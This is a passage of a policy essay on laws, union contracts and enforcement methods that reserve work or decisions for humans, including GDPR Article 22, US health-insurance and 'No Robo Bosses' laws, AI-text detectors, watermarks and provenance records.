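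The title alone doesn't determine who does the teaching. A college could assign one qualified instructor to a course in which AI explains the material, answers questions and drafts the marks. The instructor's role would then be almost nominal. To prevent this, faculty would need rules on class size or contact hours, which are usually set by contract.

Italy has adopted a broader rule for the intellectual professions, such as law, accountancy and architecture. Under Article 13 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October that year, professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and human intellectual work must predominate in their services. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language. The article sets no fine of its own, so enforcement depends mainly on professional discipline and disputes with clients.

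Whether human work prevails is hard to measure. Suppose an architect's software produces forty floor plans in a minute and the architect spends two hours choosing and correcting one. Human work prevails if a court measures time spent, but perhaps not if it counts the lines on the drawing. A court could instead ask who made the important decisions, which would fit the idea of an intellectual service better. Even then, the court would struggle to distinguish an architect who routinely accepts the software's recommendation from one who has checked it and agrees.

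Article 13's duty to inform clients is easier to apply than its requirement that human work prevail, and may matter more. A client who learns that software drafted a contract can ask for a lower fee or a different lawyer. Article 13 is therefore partly a disclosure rule and partly a looser version of an exclusion rule.

### Staffing rules

A staffing rule sets the number of people required, which avoids the problem of measuring how much work humans do. A rule the Federal Railroad Administration adopted in 2024 on safety grounds requires two crew members on most American freight trains. Rinehart notes that European railways have moved to one-person crews. That casts some doubt on the need for the second person, though American freight trains are often far longer, and a crew member may have to walk a long way to inspect a fault.

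Rhode Island requires grocery stores to keep at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation. A store running twelve self-checkouts needs four cashiers, but the rule doesn't fix the number of jobs, so the store could run three self-checkouts and employ one cashier. The rule also doesn't protect cashiers' jobs if customers start ordering groceries online.

Legislators have had less success requiring humans in driverless vehicles. California's legislature twice voted to require a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill in 2025. In Boston, city councillors have proposed requiring a human safety operator in driverless taxis.

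These proposals would cost businesses more than the rule for trains does. Two people can still haul a very long train, whereas a driverless truck with a person in the cab loses much of its economic purpose. The operator's job could also be dull, since it would involve watching the road for hours in case the system fails. If the system eventually drives more safely than people do, supporters will have to defend the rule as protection for drivers' incomes, and paying drivers directly might do that more cheaply.

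### Contracts as private reservations

Unions can reserve work for people through contracts, without legislation. The contract that ended the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike provides that AI is not a writer, because it is not a person, and that AI-generated text is not "literary material". Studios can't use AI-generated drafts to reduce a writer's credit or pay. They must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and they can't make writers use AI software. The contract mainly governs who and what is recognized as a writer and as writing. It doesn't forbid studios from generating scripts, but it removes much of the saving from generating one and then hiring a writer to improve it cheaply.

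The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, obtained weaker terms on synthetic performers, who are not real people. Under its 2023 contract, a producer who wants to use one in a human role that a union actor would otherwise have played must notify the union and bargain over it. The union can ask for payment but can't veto the use. Actors have stronger protection against digital replicas of themselves, because producers generally need their consent to create and use one.

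Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, then negotiated a six-year contract that keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment, meaning equipment that works without human interaction. Ports can introduce other new technology on terms that protect union jobs. The contract expires in September 2030.

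Some limits on AI are easier to set and enforce through a union contract than through a statute. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private employers, so a studio can agree to limits on AI scripts that a court might strike down if a legislature imposed them. Negotiators who know the work can write detailed rules about a rewrite fee or a particular crane. Union members also see violations that an inspector would miss, and the union can take a dispute to arbitration without having to persuade a prosecutor to act.

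A statute can bind employers who never signed a union contract. A new studio with no union writers can ignore the Writers Guild's contract, and so can someone who generates a film alone at home. Contracts also expire, whereas a statute generally stays in force until the legislature repeals it. The writers' and actors' 2023 agreements both ran out in 2026, so the unions had to bargain over AI again with employers whose software had improved.

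The dockworkers could win their terms because the ports could not move most containers without them. A union whose members no longer do essential work can still strike, but the employer has much less reason to settle. Workers who want contractual protection from AI therefore need to negotiate it before machines can replace them, and keep it through each renewal.

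## Decisions only a human may take

Under a decision rule, an AI system can recommend refusing someone housing benefit, for example, but the recommendation has no legal force until an authorised official adopts it. Such rules now cover loans, court judgments, health insurance and dismissals. Two governments have also made a political promise about nuclear weapons.

Legislators tend to treat three demands as one: that a human sign the decision, understand it, and be able to decide otherwise. Understanding the decision means knowing the facts of the case and why the system recommends what it does. To decide otherwise, the human needs the authority to reject the recommendation, enough time to find a reason for doing so, and protection from punishment afterwards.

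An official can sign a decision without understanding it. A junior doctor may understand exactly why the software is wrong about a patient and still follow it, because the hospital disciplines staff who overrule it. A signature is easy to check from the file, but understanding and the freedom to overrule the software are not, so a vaguely worded law is likely to produce little more than signatures.

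### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In those cases the first decision can be automated, and a human reviews it only if someone complains.

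Because of the word "solely", companies could seemingly avoid the rule by paying an employee to approve whatever the computer suggests. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made this harder. The case concerned Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after Schufa gave it negative information about her. Schufa told OQ her score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

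The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, provided that lenders relied heavily on it. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose their right to an explanation. Schufa would not have to give them one, and the bank could not because it did not know how Schufa had calculated the score.

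Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes this as the first time the Court interpreted Article 22. The judges considered how much the score influenced the refusal, not who sent the letter. By that reasoning, the decision is still automated if a bank clerk turns down everyone below a threshold. But the Court did not specify how often a lender would have to depart from a score before the score stopped counting as the decision. An employer that weighs an AI ranking against interviews and references might well fall outside the ruling.

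The rule may also become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate decisions needed for a contract, even if a human could take them. Governments were still negotiating changes to the data protection rules in May 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) set out a compromise text.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, welfare and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, two people must generally confirm the match separately before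 anyone acts on it.

The article requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but it sets no minimum time for considering one. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the article doesn't stop them from giving those people too many cases. It was due to apply from August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, amendments that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026 postponed it, until December 2027 for most of the uses mentioned here.

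### Italian judges

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows courts to use AI but reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings.

The original bill was stricter and would have allowed AI "exclusively" for organising court work and for researching case law and legal scholarship (Galgani, 2026, *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*). Galgani prefers the final version because she doubts that anyone can separate tasks that support a decision from tasks that form part of it. She thinks a narrow ban would mainly have led judges to hide their use of AI.

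The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat software that only transcribes a hearing as outside the high-risk category, but not software that also summarises the main arguments. If a summary omits the defendant's best argument, the omission may determine the outcome before the judge starts considering the case, because the judge would have full legal power to decide otherwise but wouldn't know there was a reason to.

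Italian judges must give written reasons for their rulings. Until recently, a well-reasoned judgment was good evidence that the judge had understood the case, but it is weaker evidence now that AI can draft the reasons.

### Health insurance denials

Many of the American state rules that reserve decisions for humans apply to health insurers, which refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. By August 2025, six states required a doctor or another qualified professional to do the final review before an insurer could reject a claim, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). More laws followed in 2026. The table compares some of the state laws, using the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

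| State and year | Rule | What it demands of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2026 | Insurers cannot base coverage decisions solely on AI | Take some part |
| Nebraska, 2025 | An algorithm cannot be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds | Take some part |
| Washington, 2026 | Only a licensed health professional may deny care on medical grounds | Hold a licence and make the denial |
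| Arizona, 2025 | The medical director must review each denial individually and not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Understand the case and form a view |
| Utah, 2026 | The reviewer must use independent medical judgment | Understand the case and form a view |
| Texas, 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Make the whole decision |

A doctor who approved an algorithm's denials in batches could argue that this satisfied Georgia's rule, but would break the rules in Arizona and Utah. Holland & Knight (2026) describe Utah's law as requiring the reviewer's judgment to be separate from the AI recommendation and not dictated by it. A regulator who sees only the outcome could not easily tell whether a reviewer had complied. Texas appears strictest, but it lets insurers use AI for administrative support and fraud detection, and an insurer might describe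 software that picks out doubtful claims as administrative support.

Most of these laws restrict refusals but let insurers automate approvals. That saves doctors' time for cases where a patient could lose something. It also gives insurers a small incentive to approve treatment, because an automated approval doesn't require a doctor's time.

Some states also collect information that could expose careless reviews. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, Washington requires annual reporting on denials made with AI's help, and Maryland's insurance commissioner receives quarterly figures and can investigate a significant increase in denials. Iowa requires written reasons for a denial and an attestation of the reviewer's qualifications, but the insurer's reviewers send the attestation to the doctor who requested the treatment, not to the patient, as the National Law Review notes. None of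 these provisions requires an insurer to report how long its reviewers spent on each case.

### The "No Robo Bosses" bills

In 2025, California's legislature passed its first "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). He said he shared its author's concerns but found the rules too broad.

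Newsom signed a second version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by then union leaders had told Newsom, who may run for president, that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support. He signed seven of the nine.

SB 947, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect in July 2027. Employers still may not rely solely on an automated system. If they rely primarily on one, they must have a human "corroborate" the decision and must tell the worker in writing that this happened. They may not use output that the human cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate. Workers can ask for a description of their data that the system used. Once it is clear that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

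The bill required less of the human as it moved through the legislature. An early version required an independent investigation whenever a system assisted a disciplinary decision, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A later version, according to a subsequent analysis, required one only when the employer relied primarily on the system. The enacted law doesn't mention an investigation, and it lets the human corroborate the output with the data that produced it. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing a driver for long unexplained stops. A supervisor can open the same location records and confirm the recommendation. If a faulty tracking device recorded those stops, the dismissal is still lawful under this rule unless the supervisor notices the fault.

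### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not a treaty, and it does not define control or require either government to let the other inspect its command systems.

The statement covers only the final decision, so both countries can still use AI to interpret satellite data or recommend a response. A president warned of incoming missiles might have ten minutes or less to decide, and could have full authority to refuse but no independent way to check the warning in that time.

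The best-known Soviet false alarm shows how a person can independently check a warning system. In September 1983 a satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He could not have launched anything himself, but he had his own reason to doubt the system. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles.

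### Whether the human decides

Some of the best evidence on human review predates today's AI. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool. It also said that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment, but a denial could still leave the patient with the bill.

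From 2014, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. This could be because the system was nearly always right, but the foundation also pointed to staff who lacked time or feared trouble with their supervisors. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

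In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system.

Experiments from that period support the first part of his argument. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with advice they believed came from AI. The very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the advice was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For those with little experience, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experienced radiologists were less swayed by wrong advice, but their judgment was still far from independent of it.

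Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and improve it when the human was. The combinations also did worse at choosing between options, which is what most official decisions involve, than at creating something. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them tested chatbots.

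Later studies with language models found a similar pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases. Clinicians using ordinary reference materials scored 75%, those working with the AI scored 82% to 85%, and the AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the clinicians working with it was not statistically significant. The same year, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Those who received AI advice with planted errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

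Both studies used models of the GPT-4 generation, and newer systems are far better. Better models will make fewer bad recommendations, but they will also outperform humans on more decisions, and those are the decisions where the human adds least. Some people conclude that the human should be removed, which follows only if accuracy was the rule's sole purpose.

### Signing for a system one cannot control

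The Cigna doctors seem to have come close to being nominal humans. The law required a doctor's decision, but in 1.2 seconds a doctor can only sign their name. A nominal human may also take the blame for a decision that the machine in effect made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology and its owner.

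The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car is a partial example. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had given one person the tedious job of watching for rare failures.

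In 2026, California considered a bill on a similar problem in hospitals. State law already prevents a defendant who made or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The bill, AB 2575, would also have prevented companies that develop or deploy software for clinical decisions from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the software, according to CalMatters. It would have protected workers from retaliation for overriding the software, according to Capitol Weekly. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill, objecting that hospitals could not have disciplined a worker even when the override harmed a patient.

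Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed SB 947. He also signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps so that professionals keep their independent judgment when they use such software. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law. A nurse in California therefore has a right to independent judgment but less protection for using it than the bill's supporters wanted. The hospitals' objection has some merit, since an override can be reckless. A narrower bill could have protected overrides made in good faith and for a recorded reason.

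Even a nominal signature has some value, because it identifies a person who can be questioned, sued or removed. A lawyer can ask a doctor under oath how long she spent on a claim. Voters can remove a minister who signed thousands of unlawful refusals, but they can't punish a model in a comparable way. Four months after the Cigna report, patients sued the company in California, arguing that it had let software do a review that its doctors should have done. Their case would have been weaker if there had been no duty to review.

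This defence works best when the person who signs also controls the conditions of the work. A senior manager who decides how many claims each doctor must review can reasonably answer for the result, while a doctor who must meet that quota can answer for much less. Legislators who want accountability could require both the manager and the doctor to sign.

### Designing a decision that a human makes

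Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that their staff can oversee it. Suppose an officer in a benefits office receives 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. Working without a break, the officer has 2.4 minutes for each. At Cigna's rate of 1.2 seconds a case, the officer would finish all 200 in four minutes. But if reading a file and checking the doubtful facts takes 15 minutes, the officer can properly review only 32 files a day, and the office needs seven officers instead of one.

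**Time per case.** The office could reduce the load by reserving only refusals for humans, as the insurance laws do. If 40 of the 200 recommendations are refusals, the officer has 12 minutes for each, but nobody would check the approvals, some of which will be wrong. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) gives some experimental support for allowing more time. It found that people with longer to decide were less likely to stick with an incorrect AI prediction. A daily limit on cases is probably easier to enforce than a minimum time, because an officer can leave a file open on the screen while doing something else.

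**Reasons before the recommendation.** The officer could record a provisional decision and a short reason before seeing the AI's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, but participants liked them less. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who committed themselves first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Everett's clinicians also did no better when they gave their opinion before the AI did. The evidence that this step improves accuracy is therefore mixed, but the step produces a record of the officer's independent view, which an appeal tribunal could use.

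**Measured disagreement.** An office can count how often its officers reject a recommendation, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. At the Polish rate, the officer would reject about one recommendation a day. If the AI makes one mistake a day, the officer could be catching every one, but if it makes ten, the officer is missing at least nine.

Planted errors can show whether a human reviewer catches bad recommendations. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. A benefits office could give each officer five false recommendations a day and stop them before they reached a claimant. After 20 working days it would have 100 test cases per officer, enough to distinguish someone who catches 90 from someone who catches 10.

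Planting errors may also keep people alert. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading files is a different task, but the result suggests that officers will get worse at spotting mistakes as AI makes fewer of them. Even an office with an excellent system would then need to keep testing its staff, and to reduce their caseload if they stop noticing the planted errors.

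## Whether a human-only rule can be enforced

A benefits office can test its officers with planted errors because it employs them and runs the system they use. Most people who enforce human-only rules are outsiders who see the work only after it is finished. They can examine the product, how it was made, the person who was supposed to do the work, or the paperwork in which that person vouches for it.

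### Detectors and false accusations

Someone who has only a finished text can run it through an AI-text detector. Some detectors are classifiers trained on large samples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the words are, since language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Both estimate how closely a text resembles machine writing, without any record of how it was written.

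The best commercial detectors are now accurate when a text is entirely human or entirely AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by established writers, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated, though that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three detected at least 99% of the passages that AI had written from a short, plain request, but they missed 10% to 18% of passages in which the AI imitated a particular author.

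Some AI-text detectors are far less accurate than others. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human texts for AI writing, while the detector Pangram made almost no errors. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 81% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated.

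When most people are honest, even a detector with a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a contest receives 10,000 entries, 500 of them made by AI, and the organisers use a detector that catches 90% of the AI entries and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones (its false-positive rate). They will accuse 450 people correctly and 95 falsely, so about 17% of the accused are innocent. The table shows how that share changes with the number of AI entries and the false-positive rate.

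| AI entries among 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 450 | About 10 | 2% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | About 100 | 69% |
| 500 | 3% | 450 | 285 | 39% |

The third row has the same detector as the first, but cheating is rarer, so most of the accused are innocent. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, make this argument about peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. Organisers can still use a flag to decide whom to question, but a flag without other evidence is poor grounds for punishment.

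The 3% rate in the last row is realistic for a rule that lets people polish their own writing with AI. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took peer reviews written before ChatGPT and had language models improve their grammar and flow. Pangram and GPTZero each classified about 3% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates for the abstracts of published papers. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, but after a language model revised the wording, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%.

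Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the structure and meaning of each review, while Karr and colleagues asked for better prose with at least some changes. People who use a model to "polish" a text presumably give both kinds of instruction, and an enforcer who sees only the result cannot know which kind was given.

Many rules allow some uses of AI and forbid others, so a more accurate detector of AI-written text would not be enough to enforce them. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare two peer reviewers. One writes an assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, which most conferences forbid, but writes the whole review without AI. A detector will rate the first review as more likely to be AI-written, even though only the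 second reviewer did something most conferences forbid.

### Watermarks

AI companies can watermark their models' output to make it easier to recognise. A language model often has several acceptable choices for the next word. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that a secret key can influence which one the model picks. The text reads normally, but anyone who has the key can count how often the favoured choices appear and judge whether the text came from that model. Google has marked text from its Gemini products this way since 2024. Anthropic does so for Claude models released after 2 August 2026, when the EU's labelling rules took effect.

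Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of Google's method for marking AI-written text on two freely available models. They set the detector to mistakenly flag 1% of unmarked text. The detector caught 39% of marked passages that were 200 tokens long and 56% to 59% of those that were 400 tokens long (roughly 300 words). It did little better than chance on computer code, where a model has few choices about what to write next. The companies' own systems may work better, but no outsider has been able to audit them.

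A watermark shows that a particular company's model produced the wording, which is more specific than a resemblance to machine writing, but it does not show who had the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who ask Claude to tidy or translate their own draft could get an AI watermark on it. A missing watermark shows very little, because each company uses its own key and many models have no watermark. A contest judge would need access to each company's detector, and Anthropic currently limits access to its own.

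### Records of the process

A provenance record is information attached to a file that describes how, when and by whom the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. A camera or editing program adds a digital signature to the record, and software can use the signature to check whether anyone has altered the file or the record since. A valid signature from a camera is strong evidence that the picture came from that camera, though not that the scene was what it appeared to be. Most files have never had a provenance record, so a missing one proves nothing about how the file was made.

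*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, 2026), a Microsoft report, assesses C2PA, watermarks and "fingerprints", which are codes that software calculates from a file's content. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers modelled 60 combinations of the three methods, and only 20 allowed a confident conclusion. All 20 relied on a valid signed record, either attached to the file or kept in storage and retrievable through a watermark.

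Signed records also put privacy at risk, because C2PA signatures rely on certificates that can identify the signer. Microsoft is working on ways to check a record without revealing who signed it. Until such methods are common, a photographer who documents police violence may have good reason to leave the record off the picture, even though a newspaper would then find the picture harder to trust.

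Writers can offer drafts and version histories as evidence of how they wrote a text. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, required papers in its track for opinion pieces to be substantially human-written. The organisers ran all 969 submissions through the AI detector Pangram, which checked them in sections of about 100 words. They rejected 178 papers outright, most of them because Pangram had flagged at least 80% of the text. It had flagged less than half the text in each of the 159 papers it checked from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT. Another 123 submissions to NeurIPS fell just short of the threshold for outright rejection. To avoid rejection, their authors had to supply a version from before they used AI, a version from just after the AI's largest edits, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance.

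A version history can show that an argument existed before AI edited the wording, but not that the author thought of it unaided. Sharing it also exposes abandoned ideas and private comments to strangers. NeurIPS put the burden of proof on authors who use AI heavily, so that volunteers don't have to investigate every case. That is reasonable if authors know in advance that they must keep records, but the policy they had agreed to did not mention records.

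Supervision avoids most of these problems and works well for mathematics olympiads, but it only suits work that can be done in a few hours. Watching a novelist for two years would be impractical, and few novelists would agree to it.

### Credentials that prove someone is human

Some rules depend on who takes part rather than on how a text was written. A city that consults residents online might want to accept one response per person and none from bots. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for cases like this. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there, so it can limit each person to one account but cannot learn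 their name or track them on other websites.

Most of the loss of privacy happens when people apply, because the issuer has to examine their identity documents or bodies. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in Spain. People who lack documents or refuse a scan could also lose access to services.

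A credential proves that a human obtained it, but not that a human wrote what was sent from the account, since the holder can paste in a chatbot's answer. Credentials would therefore help to reserve a vote or a place in a consultation for humans, but not a literary prize.

### Signed statements and penalties

The easiest way to enforce a human-only rule is to ask people to sign a statement that they followed it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had to attest that they had not used generative AI, but the programme did not screen their essays. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified with high confidence as AI-written. GPTZero classified almost no essays from before ChatGPT this way, so false positives cannot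 explain much of the result.

Admissions officers could often tell AI writing from human writing, though far less reliably than software could, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written by AI. Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay reduced an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles. Applicants probably did not know about this penalty, so it probably did not deter them from using AI.

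For someone who only weighs costs and benefits, a rule deters cheating if:

chance of being caught × penalty > saving from using AI

Suppose a firm saves $50,000 a year by secretly giving a reserved job to AI. To deter the firm, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million if inspectors catch 2% of such firms each year, or $100,000 if they catch half. If skipping the human check on a dismissal saves a manager an hour worth $60, the $500 penalty in California's SB 947 deters only if the state catches more than 12% of violations.

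False accusations also weaken deterrence, because people gain less by obeying a rule if they may be punished anyway. Strictly, the first term in the formula should be the difference between a cheat's risk of punishment and an honest person's. Karr and colleagues found that this difference can be negative, since authors who made light use of AI were more likely to be flagged than people who deliberately tried to avoid detection.

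In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some of its peer reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them for limited purposes. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid a check in the papers, which flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under it. They estimated the chance of even one false positive among all those reviews at about 1 in 10,000. They then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken the rule (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

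In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the survey counted reviewers rather than reviews and left out those already caught. Very roughly, they suggest that the organisers detected one violation in 15. At that rate, the penalty had to be more than 15 times as large as the saving to deter reviewers. If AI saved a reviewer five hours, the penalty had to exceed 75 hours of work, and a rejected paper usually represents much more. Reviewers broke the rule anyway, often because of their workload or because they were unsure what it allowed. Some may also have thought that nobody would check.

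The ban did change behaviour, so a rule that people can usually break without being caught may still lead many of them to comply. Among reviewers who could use AI for limited purposes, 91.5% said they had used it, about four times the share under the ban. The real effect may be smaller, since reviewers who broke the ban may not have admitted it. When the organisers randomly assigned willing reviewers to the two policies, Pangram classified 48% of the reviews written under the ban as human, compared with 35% of those written under the policy that allowed limited use.

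Organisers can also penalise lying about AI use more heavily than the use itself. ICLR, another machine learning conference, allows authors to use language models but rejects papers that use them extensively without disclosing it. NeurIPS rejected 22 papers under a lower threshold of half the text flagged, because their authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing.

Auditors can look for evidence outside the work itself. They would have reason to suspect a firm that bills for 3,000 human-written reports a month but employs only four people. Employees know more than any auditor, and the law can pay them to report violations. Under the US False Claims Act, whistleblowers who expose fraud against the federal government usually receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are less useful when a firm has automated most of its work, because it has few employees who could report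 it.

### Work beyond the rule's reach

Even perfect evidence is of little use if the work is done where the rule does not apply. If one country reserved bookkeeping for humans, its companies could send their accounts to a country where software does the job. A hospital could likewise send X-rays abroad to be read, but not its nursing, which has to be done in person.

A government can apply a human-only rule to what people sell or use within its borders, wherever the work happened. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers some foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A human-only rule is harder to enforce for goods, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a person or a robot sewed a shirt. The US presumes that goods from Xinjiang in China involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A similar presumption about robots would make importers prove that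 people made the goods, but officials would still need reliable evidence from foreign factories, and other countries would probably object.

Human-only rules mostly restrict sellers, because customers can use AI themselves. Someone can ask a chatbot instead of a lawyer to explain a contract, and a government could prevent this only by monitoring private conversations.

In the United States, federal law could override state rules. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would prohibit states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had enacted neither by early December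 2026.

Whether an override would affect a human-only rule depends largely on wording. The House draft would probably not affect a rule about who may practise medicine or how many people must crew a train, because neither concerns the development of models. A broader override of "AI laws" could threaten the Illinois act on AI therapy but leave the state's ordinary licensing laws intact, even though both can keep a chatbot from practising. States that want their human-only rules to survive therefore have a reason to write them as requirements for people, without mentioning AI.

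### Which rules are easiest to police

The table compares the five kinds of rule by what an enforcer has to find out.

| Kind of rule | What an enforcer must observe | How cheating shows | What happens as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule | Who or what does the work | An AI service advertises openly; secret use by a licensed person rarely shows | Open sales stay visible, but secret use saves more and leaves fewer mistakes |
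| Staffing rule | Whether the required people are present | An empty seat or a missing name on the payroll | Checking stays easy, but employers gain more by breaking the rule |
| Decision rule | Who took the decision, and whether they considered it | A missing signature; implausibly short reviews | Signatures stay easy to check, but real consideration becomes harder to prove |
| Recognition rule | How someone made the work for which they claim a right or prize | Missing drafts, a detector's flag, a tip-off or a confession | The work itself gives less away |
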